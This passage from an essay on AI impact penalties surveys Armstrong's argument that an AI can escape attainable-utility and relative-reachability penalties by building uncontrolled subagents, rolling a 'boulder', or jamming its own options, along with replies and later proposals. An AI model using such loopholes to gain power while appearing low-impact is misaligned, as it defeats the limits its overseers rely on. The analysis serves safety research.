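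The penalty still constrains the new robot. If the short corridor ran across the red button, sending the robot that way would bring a penalty, because the AI could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting for the robot to arrive. Armstrong then changes the auxiliary reward so that it requires a robot to stay on the button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now cross without penalty by staying for two. The AI's own robot cannot avoid the penalty this way, because the measure is calculated as if it would stay for whatever number of turns earned the reward. The penalty, which was supposed to limit what the AI could do, therefore limits only what actually happens in the subagent's case.

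Armstrong's *Appendix*, a companion post about how a subagent could become powerful, shows how much this loss can matter. Its grid has a long corridor lined with glowing squares that permanently give any robot the ability to teleport. Because of the penalty, the AI's robot zigzags down the corridor, always keeping two moves away from the nearest glowing square. If the AI can build a subagent, the subagent walks straight onto a glowing square and teleports to the goal. This adds nothing to the penalty, which was meant to prevent this kind of power.

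### A boulder in the corridor

The obvious repair is to also count what the subagent could do, since the AI could have programmed it to turn towards the red button. Armstrong replied that somebody would first have to identify the subagent, which is the problem limiting influence was supposed to avoid. They would also have to say which policies the subagent could have followed.

The second robot might have no choices. It could be a brainless machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder that the AI sets rolling down the corridor. It makes little sense to ask what the AI could achieve if the boulder decided to turn south as it passed the red button. Armstrong asked how the robot differs from the boulder, since its program keeps it on course just as momentum keeps the boulder on course.

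The adaptation test would distinguish the boulder from a robot that could replan its route. But a penalty based on this test would not cover the boulder, so an AI that needed only to get something down the corridor could avoid the penalty by rolling one.

### When it helps to give up control

The subagent escapes the penalty only if the AI cannot direct it. Suppose the subagent would obey if the AI shouted "go south" as the subagent passed the red button. The AI could then have the button pressed in one move, which would raise its attainable value to 0.9 and incur the penalty of 0.47. An obedient subagent would have to take the winding route to avoid this penalty.

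A penalty on gains in power therefore covers the helpers an AI controls but not those it has set free. The weather AI's owners need nearly the opposite, because the devoted man is more likely than the technician to carry on after Friday.

Penalties on lost power work in the opposite way. Armstrong moves the red button so that the AI's robot starts 15 moves away, which gives the AI an attainable value of about 0.21. The second robot now has no legs, so the AI has to give it those of its own robot. If the AI then lets the second robot go, it can no longer reach the red button or send anyone there, so its attainable value falls to zero and it incurs a penalty of 0.21. Having the second robot press the red button on its way only postpones the loss, because the button gives a reward only once.

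The AI avoids this penalty by keeping control of the second robot. As long as it could order the robot to the red button in time, it has lost no power, even if it sends the robot to the blue button instead. The subagent is then just an extension of the AI, and the penalty still protects what it was meant to protect.

If the penalty counts both gains and losses, as in Turner et al.'s method, the AI needs a subagent it controls to exactly the right degree. In the grid with the red button 8 moves away, the robot with the legs would have to stay within 8 moves of the button and take exactly 8 moves to reach it when ordered. Armstrong compares this to someone who carries very little cash but keeps a bank card in case they need more.

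With many auxiliary rewards, the AI would have to strike many such balances at once, and Armstrong did not prove that it always could. He argued that a capable AI would probably find a way, since he had found some himself. The penalty also doesn't have to be zero. Nearly any useful action incurs some penalty, so a subagent is worth building if it incurs a smaller penalty than the alternatives. It seems plausible that a very capable AI could build one, but this is a conjecture about the AI's abilities, whereas the examples on the grid can be checked move by move.

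### Three measures compared

Armstrong also considers relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable. Unlike attainable utility preservation, relative reachability does not penalise an AI for making states easier to reach.

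He asks, for each measure, whether an AI could build a subagent and whether that subagent would neutralise the penalty. The answers depend on the baseline, so the table gives them for both the inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at just that step.

| Measure | What it limits | Can the AI build a subagent? | Neutralised with the inaction baseline? | Neutralised with the stepwise baseline? |
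|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Losses in what the AI can reach | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Gains and losses in what the AI can achieve | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

The stepwise baseline fails completely because an AI that has built a subagent can choose to do nothing from then on. Its behaviour then matches the baseline, so it incurs no penalty, whatever the subagent does. In one of Armstrong's examples, the AI programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then act without restriction.

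Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline to keep an AI from undoing its own good work. They describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so under the inaction baseline the robot has an incentive to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Designers who return to the inaction baseline to guard against subagents may therefore reintroduce it.

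Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine the spirit of attainable utility much more than that of relative reachability. Attainable utility was meant to keep an AI from becoming powerful, and a subagent lets it become powerful anyway. With a subagent, the AI can still reach many states, which is the ability relative reachability was meant to preserve.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) are less comfortable with relative reachability. They point out that an AI can still use a subagent to gain power, and that a powerful enough AI could change a great deal while keeping all the required states within reach. They think the extra power would be less of a problem for a measure based on the state of the world, such as twenty billion questions.

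But with a measure based on the world, somebody has to decide which changes matter. Naiff and Goel retell an example in which an AI realises that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. The list of questions therefore has to reflect what people care about, although one attraction of low impact was that designers wouldn't have to specify human values in full. Naiff and Goel hope that impact is easier to specify than value, since people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can usually agree that it is a major event.

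### Tying one's own hands

The AI can avoid the penalty without a subagent. In the grid with the two buttons, suppose the AI can jam its own robot so that the robot cannot turn while walking. The robot can then go straight down the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 moves. It passes close to the red button but cannot turn towards it, so the AI's attainable value never rises and the AI incurs no penalty.

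Armstrong's general point is that an AI can avoid a penalty based on what it could do in future by restricting its own future actions. It could do this physically, in its program, or by letting an opportunity pass. A subagent makes this easier because the AI can choose very precisely what it will and won't do.

In his extreme case, the AI puts itself in a box inside a larger robot. The robot promises to obey any orders from the box in certain circumstances that will never arise, and the AI in the box never says anything. The robot has the AI's goal but a weaker penalty, so it is equally dangerous whether one calls it the AI's subagent or the same AI with fewer restrictions.

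Naiff and Goel likewise describe subagents as a symptom of a more general problem, because an AI could instead persuade a human to do what it wanted. Even a perfect definition of "subagent" would not fix the penalty, since an AI could jam its own steering without building anything. The earlier argument against direct restriction relied instead on the gaps that an imperfect definition left for an AI to exploit.

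### Alice, Bob and the vase

A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures* traced the loophole to the part of the formula that subtracts what the AI could achieve by doing nothing. Removing that part would make the AI responsible for the total, but would also give it an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. He thought the formula could not distinguish a subagent from a nearby human.

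The commenter suggested that the missing idea was responsibility. If Alice and Bob's son, Carl, breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on Carl's age and many other factors. People settle such cases with a complicated set of rules. The commenter therefore expected that a reliable impact measure for complicated environments would have to include a lot of specific knowledge about them, even though simple measures did surprisingly well in simple environments.

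Alexander Turner, first author on *Conservative Agency*, disagreed. He replied that if the AI could observe the whole state of the world, the modified penalty would stop people only from actually achieving the auxiliary goals, and that otherwise the modification seemed "a pretty decent idea". He also said there was already evidence that simple measures worked in complex environments. He called responsibility a "red herring" and said the conceptual solution to measuring impact was quite simple.

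Turner has a point about responsibility. The boulder is responsible for nothing, and settling who was to blame for its path wouldn't make a measure any better at stopping it. But he doesn't explain in his reply how a simple measure would deal with the subagent. In a comment on Armstrong's *Appendix*, he had called the gap between an AI's measured power and its real power the primary remaining open challenge in the field. He thought researchers should be able to find a clean definition of an AI's own power that would still work despite such tricks.

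Turner next proposed penalising an AI for becoming better able to achieve its main goal, rather than unrelated goals. He argued that an AI can fool a measure of its ability to reach a red button it doesn't care about, but can't become much better at achieving its own goal without raising its score on a measure of that ability. He thought there was a 65% chance that this was the better penalty for superhuman AIs. A critic objected that such an AI would probably either do nothing or pursue its goal without restraint, depending on the size of the penalty. The critic knew of only one test, on a small grid.

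### Proposals since 2023

Later work has done more to improve impact penalties in other respects than to deal with subagents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) is more pessimistic than Turner about complex environments. It argues that existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require the environment's state to be observable. An AI that can send emails and rent computers works in a world that neither it nor its owners can fully observe.

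*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to make attainable utility preservation more practical. It lists three problems with the original method: someone has to work out how well the AI could achieve every auxiliary reward, there is no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees how often the AI will break its limits. The paper allows other scoring functions in place of attainable rewards and adjusts λ while the AI is running. This gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

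Subagents are not among the three limits. A long-run guarantee is useful for an AI that makes thousands of similar decisions, since the designers can count its mistakes and increase the penalty. It would be less useful to the weather AI's owners. Creating the programs takes only one decision, and any bad results may come after Friday, when there is no longer an AI whose λ they could adjust.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) returns to the condition that an AI's helpers should accept correction too. It calls everything that descends from an AI, including its helpers' own helpers, "secondary agents". An AI may avoid building a correctable helper because somebody might later change the helper's goal. The paper removes this reason by letting the AI reject updates to its secondary agents as well as to itself. It also considers a penalty for creating any agent that does not pass correctability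 on to its descendants.

This limits which subagents an AI creates without trying to measure its effect on the world. But the analysis depends on knowing which actions create the wrong kind of agent. In a simulation, the designer can list those actions. For the weather AI, listing them would be as hard as deciding what counts as a "spawn" action in Nayebi's design.
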